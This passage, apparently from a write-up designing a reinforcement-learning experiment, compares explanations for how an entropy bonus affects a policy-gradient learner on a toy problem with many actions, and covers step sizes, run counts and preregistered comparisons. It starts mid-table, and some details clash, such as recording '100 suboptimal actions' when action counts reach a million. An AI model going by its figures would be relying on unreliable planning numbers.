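| 1,000,000 | 13.6 | 0.000001 | 2% |

With a coefficient of 0.001, the final probability is practically 100 percent in every row. Shen's bias explanation therefore predicts no visible effect at that coefficient and a very large one at 0.1. The three explanations make different predictions:

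| Explanation | More actions, same initial success probability | Higher initial success probability, same number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Too few successful samples | Little change | Earlier first success, and many more runs learn |
| Bias of the final policy | At 0.1, final probability falls from 93% to 2% | At 0.1, final probability stays at 18% |
| Pull towards uniform, flat start | Bonus first helps at 1,000 actions, is neutral at 10,000 and hinders above that | Bonus is neutral at 0.00001 and hinders above that |

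More than one explanation may be right. The runs without a bonus are also a check on the design. When the initial success probability is fixed, their results should barely depend on the number of actions. If the results change a lot, something else in the set-up must differ.

The two starts can also give different results for the bias. In the flat start, the worthless actions already hold most of the probability, so training can settle near the values in the table. In the peaked start, most worthless actions have tiny probabilities, and plain gradient ascent raises their logits very slowly. Even with a million actions, the optimal action's probability could stay above 90 percent for the whole experiment, in which case the bias would exist but not matter within the training budget.

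For plain gradient ascent, a reasonable choice is groups of 64, a group-mean baseline and a step size of 5. An optimal action that starts at 0.0001 should then become common after about 2,000 updates. A limit of 10,000 updates, or 640,000 attempts, leaves enough time for this but not for most runs that start at 0.00001. For each run, the experimenter should record:

- the update at which the learner first samples the optimal action, and how many times it samples that action in total
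- the exact probabilities of the optimal action and of the 100 suboptimal actions
- the policy's entropy and average reward.

Seven combinations of number of actions and initial success probability, each tested with two starts and three coefficients, give 42 conditions. At 100 runs per condition, the total is 4,200 runs, with the same random seeds used for every coefficient. Testing every number of actions with every initial success probability would raise the seven combinations to 16 and show whether the number of actions matters more when success is rarer.

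Patterson and colleagues warn against forming a hypothesis after seeing the results, so the experimenter should write down the predictions and main comparisons first. With three main comparisons, the usual correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold for each from 5 percent to 1.7 percent.

Repeating all 42 conditions with Adam would double the number of runs and test the effect of the optimiser. Under plain gradient ascent, a coefficient of 0.001 should make almost no difference, because it changes the optimal action's initial gradient by less than 1 percent. If it helps only under Adam, Adam's rescaling is the likely cause, and could also be the cause in Shen's toy.
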